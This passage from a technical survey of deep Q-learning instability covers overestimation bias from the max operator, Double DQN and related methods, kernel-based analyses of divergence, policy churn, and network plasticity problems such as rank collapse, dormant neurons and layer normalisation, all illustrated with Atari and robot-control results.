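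Comparisons between settings may also change with more data. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, found that the ranking of algorithms after 100,000 interactions with the game does not carry over to 200 million frames. The theoretical part of the argument uses a known result for linear functions in tasks of fixed length. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the reward an agent loses while learning over K episodes grows as

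d√K + √d · I · K

where d is the number of features and I is the inherent Bellman error. Take a small class with d = 10 and I = 0.1, and a large one with d = 100 and I = 0.001. The small class has the lower total until about 86,000 episodes, after which the large one is better. By the same logic, a comparison of network sizes at 20 million frames need not hold at 200 million. The formula describes total reward lost and not the size of the value estimates, so it gives no direct prediction for soft divergence.

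No later study appears to have repeated the 2018 grid at full length, probably partly because of the computing time required. Each run by Nagarajan and colleagues took 2 to 3.5 days on a graphics processor, and at that rate the grid's 57,456 runs would take between 300 and 550 years of processor time.

### More updates per step

Newer evidence has come mostly from agents that train more often on the same data. Van Hasselt and colleagues made one gradient step for every four steps in the game. *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (2024) made 32 for every step, 128 times as many. It used Soft Actor-Critic, a relative of DQN for continuous actions such as the forces on a robot's joints. On a simulated running task, the value estimates diverged at arbitrary points in training. They diverged even on the training data, where the loss also became very large, so the network was failing to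 fit its own targets. The researchers conjecture that poor coverage of states and actions causes the divergence.

In the theory, more gradient steps bring each regression closer to its minimum, which should make the algorithm more like neural FQI. In these runs, the extra steps made the regression fail. If the conjecture about coverage is right, the bound allows this failure but does not explain why it occurs on the training data, because poor coverage in the bound does harm only outside that data.

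Nagarajan and colleagues found a milder effect on Atari. Their new algorithm, which trains two value functions, scored worse on 11 games when they updated it every four steps instead of every eight. They argue that less frequent updates keep the data more stationary, which would bring training closer to the fixed distribution that Fan and colleagues assume. But Double DQN did not benefit from the lower rate, so the explanation may not apply to ordinary DQN.

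*Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing $|Q|$ Is Not* (2026) found no divergence under ordinary settings in a small DQN experiment on the MinAtar version of Breakout, with up to four updates per step and between 40,000 and 300,000 frames. None of 172 distinct standard runs produced a value estimate above 10,000 or a loss above a million, and the largest estimate was 87.3. This is weaker evidence for DQN's stability than 172 runs would normally provide, because in most of them the target period was longer than the run, so the agent never bootstrapped from an updated target network. Only ten runs combined four updates per step with 300,000 frames, and zero failures in ten runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 28%.

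The same experiment included eight runs designed to be unstable, with a replay buffer of only 64 transitions and a target network copied at every step. In all eight, the estimates passed 200 within 3,108 frames.

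## Overestimation of action values

The best-understood cause of overestimation is the maximum in DQN's target, which makes the target too high on average even when the errors in the estimated action values average to zero.

### Why the maximum is biased

Let Q̂(a) be a noisy estimate of the value of action a. The highest estimate in a state is at least as high as the estimate for any particular action, so its average is at least as high as that action's average. This is true of every action, including the one with the highest average, so

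E[max_a Q̂(a)] ≥ max_a E[Q̂(a)]

The two sides are equal only if one action always has the highest estimate. Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, points out that the average is over repetitions of the whole experiment, so in a single run the maximum can also be too low.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the size of the bias for n actions with the same true value and independent errors, spread uniformly between −ε and ε. The highest of n random points in an interval lies on average n/(n+1) of the way up, so the highest error averages

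−ε + 2ε · n/(n+1) = ε(n−1)/(n+1)

With two actions this is ε/3. With all 18 Atari actions it is 17ε/19, or about 0.89ε.

The bias shrinks quickly as the gap between the actions' values grows. If the best action is ahead by more than 2ε, it always has the highest estimate and there is no bias. With two actions, a gap of ε reduces the bias from ε/3 to ε/24. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected a large bias in navigation, where several movements are often about equally good, and a small one in games, where few moves are good. Atari games seem to be closer to navigation. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues, 2026) cites a Seaquest agent whose values averaged 15, while the average gap between its best and second-best actions was 0.04. Errors of just over 0.02 can reverse the order of two such actions.

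Overestimation does not require independent errors. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, proved that if the estimates for m equally good actions have errors that sum to zero, with a mean square of C, the maximum estimate exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m−1)). For 18 actions and errors with the same mean square as the uniform errors above, this bound is about 0.14ε.

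### How the bias accumulates

The next regression fits targets that already contain the bias, and the maximum then adds more. If the estimates are too high by b on average, the next targets are too high by γ(b + 17ε/19). Starting from zero, the excess grows until the two are equal:

b = γ/(1−γ) · 17ε/19 = 99 × 17ε/19 ≈ 89ε

Half of this excess builds up within 69 rounds. With ε = 1, the average estimate for any state worth more than about 11 would end up above 100. The maximum alone can therefore cause soft divergence if all actions are about equally good in every state and every fit makes errors of this size.

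The calculation assumes new errors in every round, whereas consecutive DQN networks probably share many of their errors. Sharing errors does not remove the bias. If each action's error never changed, the maximum would select the same overrated action every time, and the average excess would still settle at 89ε when all actions in a state lead to the same next state.

### Where the bias enters the theory

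With fresh transitions, Fan and colleagues can treat each round as a regression with unbiased noise. The overestimation therefore comes from applying T to a network that already contains errors, not from the regression step. If an error makes some action in the next state look too good, TQₖ is too high, and even a perfect regression reproduces the excess.

If every fit is right on average, given the previous network, then any bias in the average estimates relative to exact value iteration from the same start is upward, because the average of TQₖ is at least as high as T applied to the average of Qₖ. A network of limited capacity may violate this assumption by fitting some states too low in every run.

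The bounds use only the size of the one-step error. If that error is at most ε everywhere, the estimates stay within 100ε of Q*, though they may be above or below it. In the example with 18 actions, random errors that average to zero reach 89% of this limit, so the bound on the values is nearly tight there.

Reusing data breaks the argument that the targets are unbiased. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability and leaves the agent in the same state, and the data contain one record of it, with a reward of 1. Fresh data would soon include a −1. If every round instead reuses the old record, the estimate climbs to 1/(1−γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99, although the action's true value is 0.

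Random outcomes cannot cause overestimation in a deterministic game, where the recorded reward and next state are the only possible ones. But errors from the network and its training remain, and they are enough to cause it. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver showed this with ten actions that had identical true values. For each action, they fitted a polynomial to the exact values at a few states, leaving out a different pair of neighbouring states each time. The highest of the ten curves was above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial passed through all its data points but overestimated more, because it was less accurate in the gaps. A larger function class can therefore reduce approximation error and still increase overestimation, which may be one reason why larger networks diverged more often under plain Q-learning on Atari.

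### When overestimation changes the policy

Overestimation is harmless if it is the same everywhere, but it rarely is. The target for the last transition of an episode contains no estimated value, so it has no bias. In the 18-action example, the excess is about 8ε ten backups before the end of an episode and 56ε a hundred backups before. An agent that can choose between ending an episode soon and continuing will therefore tend to continue. This does little harm in a game like Breakout, where surviving is usually the right choice, but it matters when the reward comes at the end of the episode.

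Thrun and Schwartz studied tasks in which the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal. The action that enters the goal is worth 1. An action that leaves the agent next to the goal should be worth 0.99 at γ = 0.99, but with 18 equally good actions its target averages up to 0.99(1 + 17ε/19). This is more than 1 once ε exceeds 0.011, and the agent may then stay next to the goal instead of entering it.

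In their experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. With the best of their function approximators, learning failed completely at γ = 0.98. With another approximator, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although the largest reward was 1. This resembles soft divergence, though the experiment predates DQN by two decades. The inflated values fit the explanation well. The failure at a high discount factor is weaker evidence, because values also take more rounds to converge when γ is close to 1.

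Q-learning can overestimate action values even without function approximation, as van Hasselt's roulette example shows. The agent can place any of 170 one-dollar bets, almost all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or walk away with nothing. With γ = 0.95, Q-learning's estimates for the bets were all between $22.63 and $22.67 after 100,000 updates of every action. The overestimation was nearly uniform across the bets, but the estimate for walking away stayed at its correct value of 0, so the greedy policy would gamble forever. Step sizes that shrink more slowly reduced the estimates for the bets to about $9.60, but the greedy policy was the same.

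*ADDQ* (Döring, Wille et al., 2025) also distinguishes a harmless global shift in the value estimates from local differences, and derives a lower bound on the bias in a small environment. The agent goes left or right and then takes one of k actions, whose rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. After N tries of each action, the estimate for going to that side is too high on average by at least 0.67σ√(ln k)/√N at γ = 0.99. Suppose the left side has one action with an average reward of 0.1, and the right side has 18 actions with an average of −0.1 and σ = 1. After 25 tries of each, the estimate for going right averages at least 0.13, compared with 0.10 for going left. More data would correct this, but halving the bias takes four times as many tries.

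### Double Q-learning and Double DQN

Van Hasselt's Double Q-learning uses separate estimates to choose the next action and to value it. It keeps two tables of values and trains them on different transitions. To update the first table, it finds the next action with the highest value in that table but takes the action's value from the second. The second table's errors are independent of the choice, so the bias disappears in the 18-action example.

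Double Q-learning can underestimate when the actions differ in value. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, and the first table favours the wrong one a fifth of the time, the target averages 0.8 instead of 1. Döring and colleagues note that Q-learning and Double Q-learning can both fail in their left-or-right environment with the same settings, Q-learning because it overestimates and Double Q-learning because it underestimates.

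Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver introduced Double DQN, which uses the target network for the second set of estimates. It differs from ordinary DQN only in that the current network chooses the next action, so comparing the two is a fairly direct test of the maximum's effect.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" compared DQN with Double DQN on 49 Atari games, training each agent for 200 million frames with settings tuned for DQN. To measure overestimation, it compared the average value estimate with the discounted return that the trained agent achieved. DQN overestimated in all 49 games, by varying amounts. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its estimates grew enormously, and its scores began to drop at the same time. Double DQN was much more stable in both games. The median score over all the games, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%, was 93.5% for DQN and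 114.7% for Double DQN.

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver concluded that overestimation caused these instabilities, rather than the general difficulty of off-policy learning with function approximation. The evidence is good for Asterix and Wizard of Wor, where changing only the choice of action largely removed the failure. The evidence that overestimation explains instability in general is weaker. The two-state example of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy has only one action per state, so Double DQN would diverge on it just as DQN does. In later runs with double Q-learning targets on 57 games, about 10% still passed the ceiling. Reducing overestimation also did not help in every game. The score in Centipede fell from 8,309 to 4,139, and DQN already played Pong optimally while slightly overestimating its values.

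How well Double DQN corrects overestimation depends on the target period. Immediately after a copy, the current network and the target network are identical, so Double DQN computes the same target as plain Q-learning. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver therefore tripled the period in a tuned version. Tested from positions that a human player had reached, this version had a median score of 116.7%, compared with 88.4% for untuned Double DQN and 47.5% for DQN. The tuned version also explored less and used a slightly different output layer, so the longer period accounts for only part of the gain. The period's effect on the overestimation caused by the maximum is still one reason why results depend on it.

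### Training two value functions

Double DQN removes only part of the bias because the target network is an older copy of the current one and shares many of its errors. Suppose each error in the target network equals 80% of the current network's error plus independent noise. The bias per backup then falls by 20%, from 0.89ε to 0.72ε, and the accumulated bias falls from 89ε to about 71ε.

In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan and colleagues returned to the original idea of training two value functions. Each function has its own target network, and one target network chooses the next action while the other supplies that action's value. The two functions learn from different minibatches. Their main version shares all hidden layers and has a separate output layer for each function. They compared it on 57 games with Double DQN, which they updated twice as often. Their version overestimated less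 in 42 games and scored better in 47.

They also tried versions that share fewer layers. The scores are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the runs.

| Version | Layers the two value functions share | Overestimation | Score compared with Double DQN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main version | All hidden layers | Usually the highest of the three | 31% higher |
| Partly separate | Convolutional layers only | In between, often negative | 32% higher |
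| Fully separate | None | Usually the lowest, often negative | 23% higher |

The less the two functions shared, the lower their estimates were, as the theory of the bias predicts. But the fully separate networks, which had the lowest estimates of the three, had the smallest gain in score. Giving each function its own replay buffer reduced overestimation further, but it substantially lowered the scores of the separate networks on the 11 games tested. Each function then learns from only half of the data, which could hurt scores more than the lower bias helps them.

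Fewer updates do not explain the reduction in overestimation. When Nagarajan and colleagues doubled the update rate on the same 11 games, their method still overestimated less than Double DQN.

Target networks were still needed with a second value function, since preliminary runs without them performed poorly. With a target period of 2,500 updates instead of 7,500, the fully separate version did worse in three games when its networks started from different weights than when they started from the same ones. These results suggest that target networks address more than the bias of the maximum.

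These measurements compare estimates with the return the agent's own policy earns, while the bounds concern the distance to Q*. If the estimate is 20, the policy earns 10, and the best policy would earn 30, the estimate counts as too high even though it is below Q*. "DQN overestimates in every game" therefore means that DQN's estimates exceed the returns its policy earns.

Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues found that DQN still overestimates action values in all 57 games with the more modern Adam optimiser and squared-error loss. They added an output layer that applies part of each update to every action in the state. This reduced overestimation in every game, and in most games it increased the gap between the values of the two best actions relative to the size of the values. Both changes should make the greedy choice more reliable, and the overall score improved, but the researchers have not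 yet explained how the layer produces these changes.

### Rewards that reinforce the same action

The bias from taking the maximum over estimated action values requires errors that favour different actions at random. By contrast, *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which the errors systematically favour one action.

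A DQN usually computes a shared set of features from the screen, then a separate output for each action. Consecutive screens look similar, so raising an action's value on one screen also raises its value on the next. Suppose the agent fires and earns a reward of 1. Training on this transition raises the value of firing on both screens, until firing has the highest estimate on the second screen too. The training target for the first screen is then 1 plus 0.99 times the inflated value of firing on the second, and fitting it raises both values again.

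If the network replays only this transition and the two values rise together, each round replaces Q with 1 + 0.99Q. The estimate climbs towards r/(1−γ) = 100, as if every shot would hit, even if the first hit is the only reward and the true value is 1. This limit is the value ceiling, so the loop alone cannot explain estimates of over a million. If the buffer also contains a transition in which the agent fired on the second screen and missed, training on it lowers the value. The loop is therefore strongest when the agent has rarely tried the repeated action on the second screen, so it is partly a coverage problem.

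In the theory's terms, each round of the loop adds an error in the same direction to the value of the action that the maximum selects, and the data may not contain that action in that state. Double Q-learning would not remove this error, since a second value function trained on similar transitions would probably generalise in the same way.

Chen and colleagues looked for the loop in the game Alien. They counted how many transitions in each minibatch of 32 had a recorded action that was also the greedy action in the next state. If actions were chosen at random from the 18 available, 1.8 transitions would match on average. The count was consistently higher, but it would also be higher if repeating an action were often correct, such as when walking down a corridor. The proposed loop needs a positive reward, but they counted all transitions regardless of reward, so we cannot tell the two explanations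 apart from the count.

Chen and colleagues also tested a correction that stops the target from using the recorded action again in the next state whenever a transition has a positive reward. They trained agents with and without this rule for 100,000 steps on each of four games. The rule clearly improved scores in Alien, but in Amidar, Bank Heist and Breakout the difference was small, and the agent without the rule sometimes did slightly better. They attribute this to the frequent rewards in Alien, and suggest that a moderate amount of self-reinforcement can help when rewards are rare. The rule also makes the target too low whenever repeating the action really is best.

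The agent already used one network to choose the next action and another to value it, so the gain in Alien still suggests that this double estimation left some harmful error in that game. But the agent also averaged several networks, limited its targets and reset layers whose largest weights had grown out of proportion, so the experiment does not measure how strong the loop is in an ordinary DQN.

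## Experiments that change the network or the optimiser

Most finite-sample bounds for neural FQI assume that every regression finds the exact minimum of its loss. Under that assumption, a network's design matters only because it determines which functions the network can represent and how many samples it needs, and the optimiser doesn't matter. In practice, a normalisation layer, a different optimiser or a partial reset of the weights can determine whether an agent learns, even if the data and the rule for computing targets stay the same. These failures arise during gradient training, which the bounds don't cover.

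### How one update moves other values

A gradient step changes shared weights, so it also changes the values of states outside the minibatch. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, derived how large this effect is. If all action values form a vector Q and the step size α is small, one average update without a target network gives

Q_new ≈ Q + αKD(TQ − Q)

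TQ − Q contains the gap between each estimate and its Bellman update. D is a diagonal matrix with the share ρᵢ of each state-action pair in the replay buffer. K is the neural tangent kernel. Its entry Kᵢⱼ is the inner product of the gradients of the values of pairs i and j with respect to the weights, so it measures how much a step that raises one value also raises the other. When the values are stored in a table, K is the identity matrix, and correcting one value doesn't change the others. With linear features, K is constant and the formula is exact.

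In Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state example, where the estimates are w and 2w, the rows of K are (1, 2) and (2, 4). At w = 1 both targets are 1.98, so the gaps are 0.98 and −0.02, and the value of state 2 should fall slightly. But with α = 0.1 it rises from 2 to 2.094, because K also applies the correction for state 1 to state 2, with twice the weight. This raises the target for state 1, and the gap for state 1 grows from 0.98 to 1.026.

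For constant K, Achiam and colleagues proved that the update is a contraction with fixed point Q* if, for every pair i,

αKᵢᵢρᵢ < 1
(1 + γ) Σ |Kᵢⱼ|ρⱼ ≤ (1 − γ)Kᵢᵢρᵢ, summed over all j ≠ i

At γ = 0.99, the condition requires the combined influence of all other pairs on pair i to be at most 1/199 of pair i's influence on itself. Two consecutive Atari screens look almost the same, so a deep network almost certainly breaks this condition. Achiam and colleagues call it extremely restrictive and doubt that it can explain why linear methods usually work. The condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary, so breaking it does not imply divergence.

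The formula suggests four ways training can fail. The step can be too large for the approximation to hold, or small enough for that but still large enough to overshoot. The network can generalise too strongly between state-action pairs. The data can also lack some pairs, whose values then change only through generalisation, and bootstrapping spreads the resulting errors. Concentrability in the FQI bounds covers the missing data, but the other three failures depend on the step size and K, which those bounds do not contain.

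Preconditioned Q-Networks (PreQN), which Achiam and colleagues built on this analysis, cancels the effect of K within each minibatch. It computes K for the sampled transitions, solves KZ = TQ − Q for Z, and uses Z in place of the usual errors. To first order, every value in the batch then moves a fraction α of the way to its own target, as it would in tabular Q-learning. A line search shortens the step until the values move in nearly the intended direction. PreQN uses a single Q-function, no target network, and plain gradient steps instead of Adam.

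In the two-state example, adding a learnable intercept to the estimates makes K invertible. At α = 0.1, PreQN then reduces the error by at least 0.1% per step, whereas ordinary one-step Q-learning diverges. With a single weight, K has no inverse, and the best available update moves the two values in a direction far from the intended one (the cosine of the angle is 0.43). The line search would reject this update however short the step. The estimates would stop growing, but they would never improve, because changing the optimiser doesn't add functions to the class.

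Achiam and colleagues tested PreQN on five simulated robot tasks with seven runs each. It was stable and broadly comparable to TD3 and Soft Actor-Critic, two standard algorithms for continuous actions, with better results on some tasks and worse on others. PreQN occasionally diverged with ReLU units. A lower learning rate fixed this but somewhat reduced performance, and the reported results use sine units instead. This is consistent with measurements of K at initialisation, in which ReLU networks commonly had the largest off-diagonal entries relative to the diagonal, and the ratio grew with depth. But less generalisation did not always improve performance. TD3 moved its values more directly towards their targets with sine units, yet it generally scored lower than with ReLU units, for which its settings had been tuned.

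All of these tasks have continuous actions, which a separate policy network chooses. The formula also applies to DQN, but the evidence that PreQN is stable does not extend to Atari.

### Policy churn on Atari

Changes outside the minibatch are easy to see in policy churn, the share of states in which an update changes the agent's preferred action. Schaul and colleagues measured it on 15 Atari games by comparing the current network with a target network one update older, using states from the replay buffer. On average, the preferred action changed in about 9% of states per update for Double DQN and about 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with a recurrent network, the Adam optimiser and batches of 2,560 instead of 32. At 10% per update, an agent that makes ten million updates changes its preferred action in each state a million times on average. Exact value iteration on the toy game Catch changed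 the action in only 9% of states over the whole of learning.

Churn occurs partly because the best two actions often have nearly equal values. Advantage learning, which widens the gap between them by lowering the values of all but the best action, reduced churn substantially. Giving agents the full set of 18 actions in every game, many of them redundant, barely changed the rate, so duplicate actions do not explain churn. Limited capacity is also an unlikely cause, because churn was higher in wider and deeper networks. Schaul and colleagues propose that churn requires both a network in which each update can affect every state and a noisy learning process, such as one with small batches.

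Small gaps also explain why churn can be harmless. If the true gap between the two best actions were 0.04, as in the estimates of the Seaquest agent that Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues cite, taking the second-best action in 10% of states would lower the return by an average of 0.004 per step, or 0.4 in total at γ = 0.99. The same churn rate would be disastrous in states where one wrong move ends the game, so the rate alone is a poor guide to the risk of collapse. Churn can also reinforce itself. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* analyses how unintended changes in the values alter the policy, which then biases later updates.

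Churn also helps DQN explore. Schaul and colleagues let agents act with a separate copy of the network and varied how often they refreshed it. Refreshing it at least once every 1,000 updates or so kept most of the exploration benefit, while acting with a target network that changed every 7,500 updates sometimes lowered scores. A literal online version of neural FQI would keep one policy throughout each long regression, so it could explore worse than DQN even if its regressions were more accurate.

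### Networks that stop fitting new targets

In the theory, each regression is a new problem. DQN solves thousands of them in a row with the same weights, and research since 2020 has found that the network can get worse at the later ones. Four measurements dominate this work:

| Phenomenon | What researchers measure | Tests on DQN or close relatives | Tests on continuous control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
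| Rank collapse | How many directions account for 99% of the last hidden layer's singular values | Atari, small gridworlds | Soft Actor-Critic |
| Primacy bias | Lasting damage from too much training on early data | Resets on 26 Atari games | Overtraining experiments, resets |
| Dormant neurons | Units whose average activation is near zero compared with their layer | Atari | Soft Actor-Critic |
| Parameter spikes | A layer's largest weight divided by the 99th percentile of its weights, in absolute value | Atari with little data | None |

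In *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) reported rank collapse after long training on fixed Atari data, with only 20 to 100 directions still active in a layer of 512 units. They also tested neural FQI on gridworlds, where 200 gradient steps per regression reduced the rank more than 10 steps did. As the rank fell, the network's features became worse at representing Q*, and by the end of training they could not predict it at all. The bounds assume that each round reaches an exact minimum. More gradient steps should bring training closer to that minimum, but here they did harm.

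Starting each regression from fresh random weights did not prevent the collapse, so the old weights cannot be the only cause. Training on actual returns instead of bootstrapped targets did prevent it. Kumar and colleagues explain this with a model in which each regression stops early and multiplies each component of its target by g/(g + c), where g is the component's strength in the network's kernel and c depends on how early training stops. Suppose one component keeps 90% of its size each round and another keeps 50%. If the transitions don't mix them, 35% of the first and 0.1% of the second survive ten rounds, although a single regression would have represented both. This model cannot by itself explain the harm from extra gradient steps, because more steps reduce c and so reduce the shrinkage. Kumar and colleagues also analysed networks without non-linear units, which behave differently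 during training.

Later work found a less reliable link between rank and performance. Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*, trained agents on fixed data sets. With one algorithm, small batches and a narrow range of learning rates, higher rank correlated with better Atari scores. Across a wider range of models and settings, the correlation disappeared and almost reversed. Changing the activation function or adding a training objective could raise the rank without improving the policy. They also found that bootstrapping alone did not fully explain the collapse in rank. The correlation remained strong for DQN with ReLU units and many updates on fixed data, so rank can still be a useful warning sign when everything else is fixed.

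Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed the effect of early training most directly. They collected 100 transitions on a simulated task where a four-legged robot has to run, updated a Soft Actor-Critic agent 100,000 times on them, and then trained it normally. After almost a million new transitions it had still not recovered. They then trained another agent with nine updates per step. It performed poorly, but a new agent with fresh weights learned quickly when given the same replay buffer.

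In this second experiment, both agents had access to the same transitions and used the same class of networks, so the bounds' terms for coverage, sample size and approximation could not explain why one agent failed to learn from the data. The agents started from different weights, and a theorem that assumes the loss is minimised exactly has no term for starting weights.

Nikishin and colleagues reinitialised the last layers, or sometimes the whole network, at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. On Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows 100,000 agent steps in each of 26 games, this raised the interquartile mean score of SPR, a data-efficient Q-learning agent, from 0.380 to 0.478. On this scale, 0 is random play and 1 is human play. On continuous control tasks, resets raised the interquartile mean return of Soft Actor-Critic from 501 to 656. Penalising large weights and randomly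 switching off units during training were not adequate substitutes for resets.

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, traced part of the problem to targets that keep changing. In DQN on Atari, the share of inactive units rose steadily during training, and inactive units usually stayed inactive. The share still rose when the agent trained on a fixed data set, but it fell when the targets were fixed too. In an image classifier, the number of inactive units likewise fell with fixed labels and rose when the researchers repeatedly shuffled the labels. When they trained a network to imitate a strong agent, its performance got worse over time if it had already been trained with DQN, but kept improving if it was randomly initialised.

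More gradient updates per agent step led to more dormant units. Sokar and colleagues therefore gave dormant units new random input weights and set their output weights to zero, which leaves the network's output almost unchanged. On 17 Atari games, this prevented the usual collapse in performance at up to two updates per step, eight times DQN's default. It also improved performance at the default rate in the games they examined, so the problem also affects agents that train at the usual rate.

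Chen and colleagues reported parameter spikes in August 2026. They trained a Q-learning agent with one, two and four updates per step and found that the gap between the largest weights and the rest widened as the rate increased, mainly in the layers after the convolutional encoder. Part of the difference between layers may reflect their size. If all weights followed a normal distribution, the largest of the 16 million weights in the first layer after the encoder would be about 2.1 times the 99th percentile, against about 1.4 times for the 1,152 weights in the network's first layer. But layer size cannot explain why the ratio grew with the number of updates.

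They then reset any layer whose ratio exceeded a threshold. This clearly helped in only one of four games, Alien, and made little difference in the others. They suggest that resets can also destroy useful structure, and observed that networks partly recovered as new data arrived. Their complete agent, which also averages several networks and keeps target networks, scored an interquartile mean of 1.070 on Atari 100k, against 1.045 for the earlier agent BBF. BBF had the higher mean, at 2.247 against 1.799. These scores are for the whole combination, so they are weak evidence that spikes cause instability.

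### Layer normalisation and agents without target networks

Layer normalisation is meant to prevent the damage that resets repair. It shifts and scales the activations in a layer, separately for each input, so that they have a mean of zero and a fixed spread. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* gives a theoretical reason why this should stabilise bootstrapping.

Suppose a small change in the last layer's weights raises the estimate for the current state by a and the estimate for the next state by b. The error at the current state then changes by γb − a, and the update can push the weights further in the same direction if γab − a² is positive on average. Completing the square gives

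γab − a² = γ²b²/4 − (a − γb/2)² ≤ γ²b²/4

Without normalisation, b can be arbitrarily large when the next states differ from the states in the data. Layer normalisation keeps the length of the feature vector at 1 or less, so a weight change of length 1 cannot raise b above 1 (assuming an activation function with a slope of at most 1). The instability is then at most γ²/4, or about 0.245 at γ = 0.99, whatever policy produced the data. A penalty just above this limit on the last layer's weights cancels it. The remaining terms, which come from the other layers and the network's curvature, shrink as the network gets wider. Under the theorem, temporal-difference updates with shrinking step sizes therefore converge for a sufficiently wide network without a target network or a replay buffer, even on off-policy data.

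The theorem does not bound the error in the values that the estimates converge to. In the version of the two-state example whose correct values are 1 and 2, with the features halved so that neither exceeds 1, the penalty makes the estimates converge to values with the wrong sign, as ridge regularisation did. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, so unlike the bounds for neural FQI, it does not show how much data an agent needs.

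In Baird's counterexample, layer normalisation provided most of the stability and a small penalty provided the rest. In all other environments, layer normalisation was enough without a penalty. The theorem requires a penalty, so it does not strictly cover the successful Atari agents.

PQN, the algorithm based on this analysis, beat Double DQN on ten Atari games in the same number of frames, with 780,000 gradient updates instead of 12.5 million. On all 57 games, it reached Rainbow's median score after another 100 million frames and human level in 40 games. It did worst in games that are hard to explore. Removing layer normalisation significantly lowered its scores.

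PQN also differs from DQN in how it computes targets and collects data. Its targets combine returns over several lengths, weighted by a parameter λ, and λ = 0.65 did much better than one-step targets. For long segments of play, errors carry over from one round to the next by a factor of about 0.972 with this value, down from 0.99, so a constant one-step error can accumulate to 36 times its size instead of 100. PQN's data come from parallel games played with the current policy, which should improve coverage. However, a version with a buffer of a million transitions reached the same final performance in about six times the computing time, so fresh data do not seem essential for stability. In the 2015 ablations, removing the target network from an ordinary DQN without these other changes lowered scores in every game.

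Many earlier studies found that batch normalisation, which uses the average and spread of each unit over a batch of inputs, harmed DQN-style agents. *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* shows that the choice of statistics matters for C51, a variant of DQN that predicts a probability distribution over a fixed range of returns, as it does for PQN. On 26 Atari games with 5 million frames each, using stored averages in the target network cut the final score to 72% of the score without normalisation. Using the current batch's statistics raised it to 147%. The stored averages came from earlier networks and data, so they no longer matched the activations of the current target network.

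The same study varied the number of updates per agent step. C51 without normalisation and C51 with layer normalisation both improved up to two updates per step, levelled off until four, and then got worse. C51 with batch normalisation and weights constrained to a fixed norm kept improving. Its average score over training was 11.5 times that of standard C51 at eight updates per step and stayed at that level at twelve. C51's estimates cannot leave their fixed range, so unlimited growth in them cannot explain the unnormalised agent's decline. At four updates per step, that agent had the most dormant neurons and the lowest rank, which fits the earlier findings but does not show which caused which.

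Layer normalisation does not make every network trainable. In *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, PQN used layer normalisation but still failed in deeper networks, much as DQN and Rainbow did. Its gradients nearly vanished, more neurons became dormant and the rank fell. An image classifier showed the same pattern when its labels kept changing but not when they were fixed, which again suggests that moving targets are part of the cause.

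Two changes prevented the collapse in deep networks. One feeds the output of the convolutional layers directly into every later layer, which gives gradients a short path back. The other replaces the usual optimiser with Kron, which rescales each step using an approximation of the Fisher information matrix, a measure of how strongly different weight changes affect the output. Kron is similar to PreQN, because Achiam and colleagues proved that PreQN's update equals a natural-gradient step, which uses the same matrix, if both use the same samples. With both changes, PQN did better than the original version on 90% of the 57 Atari games, with a median improvement of 83%, over 200 million frames and three runs per game. This is some evidence from Atari that it helps to correct for how updates spread between states, which Achiam and colleagues had tested only on robot tasks.

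Some recent agents still use a target network. *Memory Merge DQN* (2026) builds one by merging several recent copies of the current network, and uses layer normalisation partly so that copies with different activation scales combine sensibly.

### Adding optimisation error to a bound

The error-propagation bounds hold whether the one-step error comes from too few samples, a small function class or a failure of gradient descent. In this sense they already cover rank collapse and dormant neurons, which would increase that error. A useful guarantee would also have to bound the error before training starts.

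Existing bounds that drop exact minimisation assume either that each regression restarts from favourable weights or that training begins close to the solution. The experiments on primacy bias and dormant neurons suggest that in DQN, the error of one regression depends on the regressions before it. A bound for DQN would therefore need a term for the state of the network, and a proof that this state does not deteriorate. Resetting the network, as Nikishin and colleagues did, is a cruder way to avoid this problem, and it brings the algorithm closer to the setting of the bounds that assume restarts.

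A network's deterioration could stall learning without making its values diverge. At γ = 0.99, a network that closes half of the gap to its Bellman update everywhere in each target period halves its largest error in 138 periods. If it closes only 1% of the gap, halving the error takes about 6,900 periods, or about a third of a 200-million-frame run with the target network copied every 10,000 frames. Stalled learning fits the plateaus and lost gains that researchers usually report for networks with many dormant neurons better than it fits value estimates in the millions.

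Divergence requires the network to move some values away from their targets. Whether it does so depends on K as well as on how much of the gap it closes. For linear features, *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* accounts for both effects with a finite number of gradient steps per copy, but only because K stays constant. In a DQN, K changes with every update, so a finite-sample bound would have to control it throughout training.

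Policy churn would remain difficult even then, because a bound on the average error does not determine which greedy actions an update will change. The average error can be small whether the policy switches harmlessly between actions of equal value or makes a fatal mistake in a rare state.

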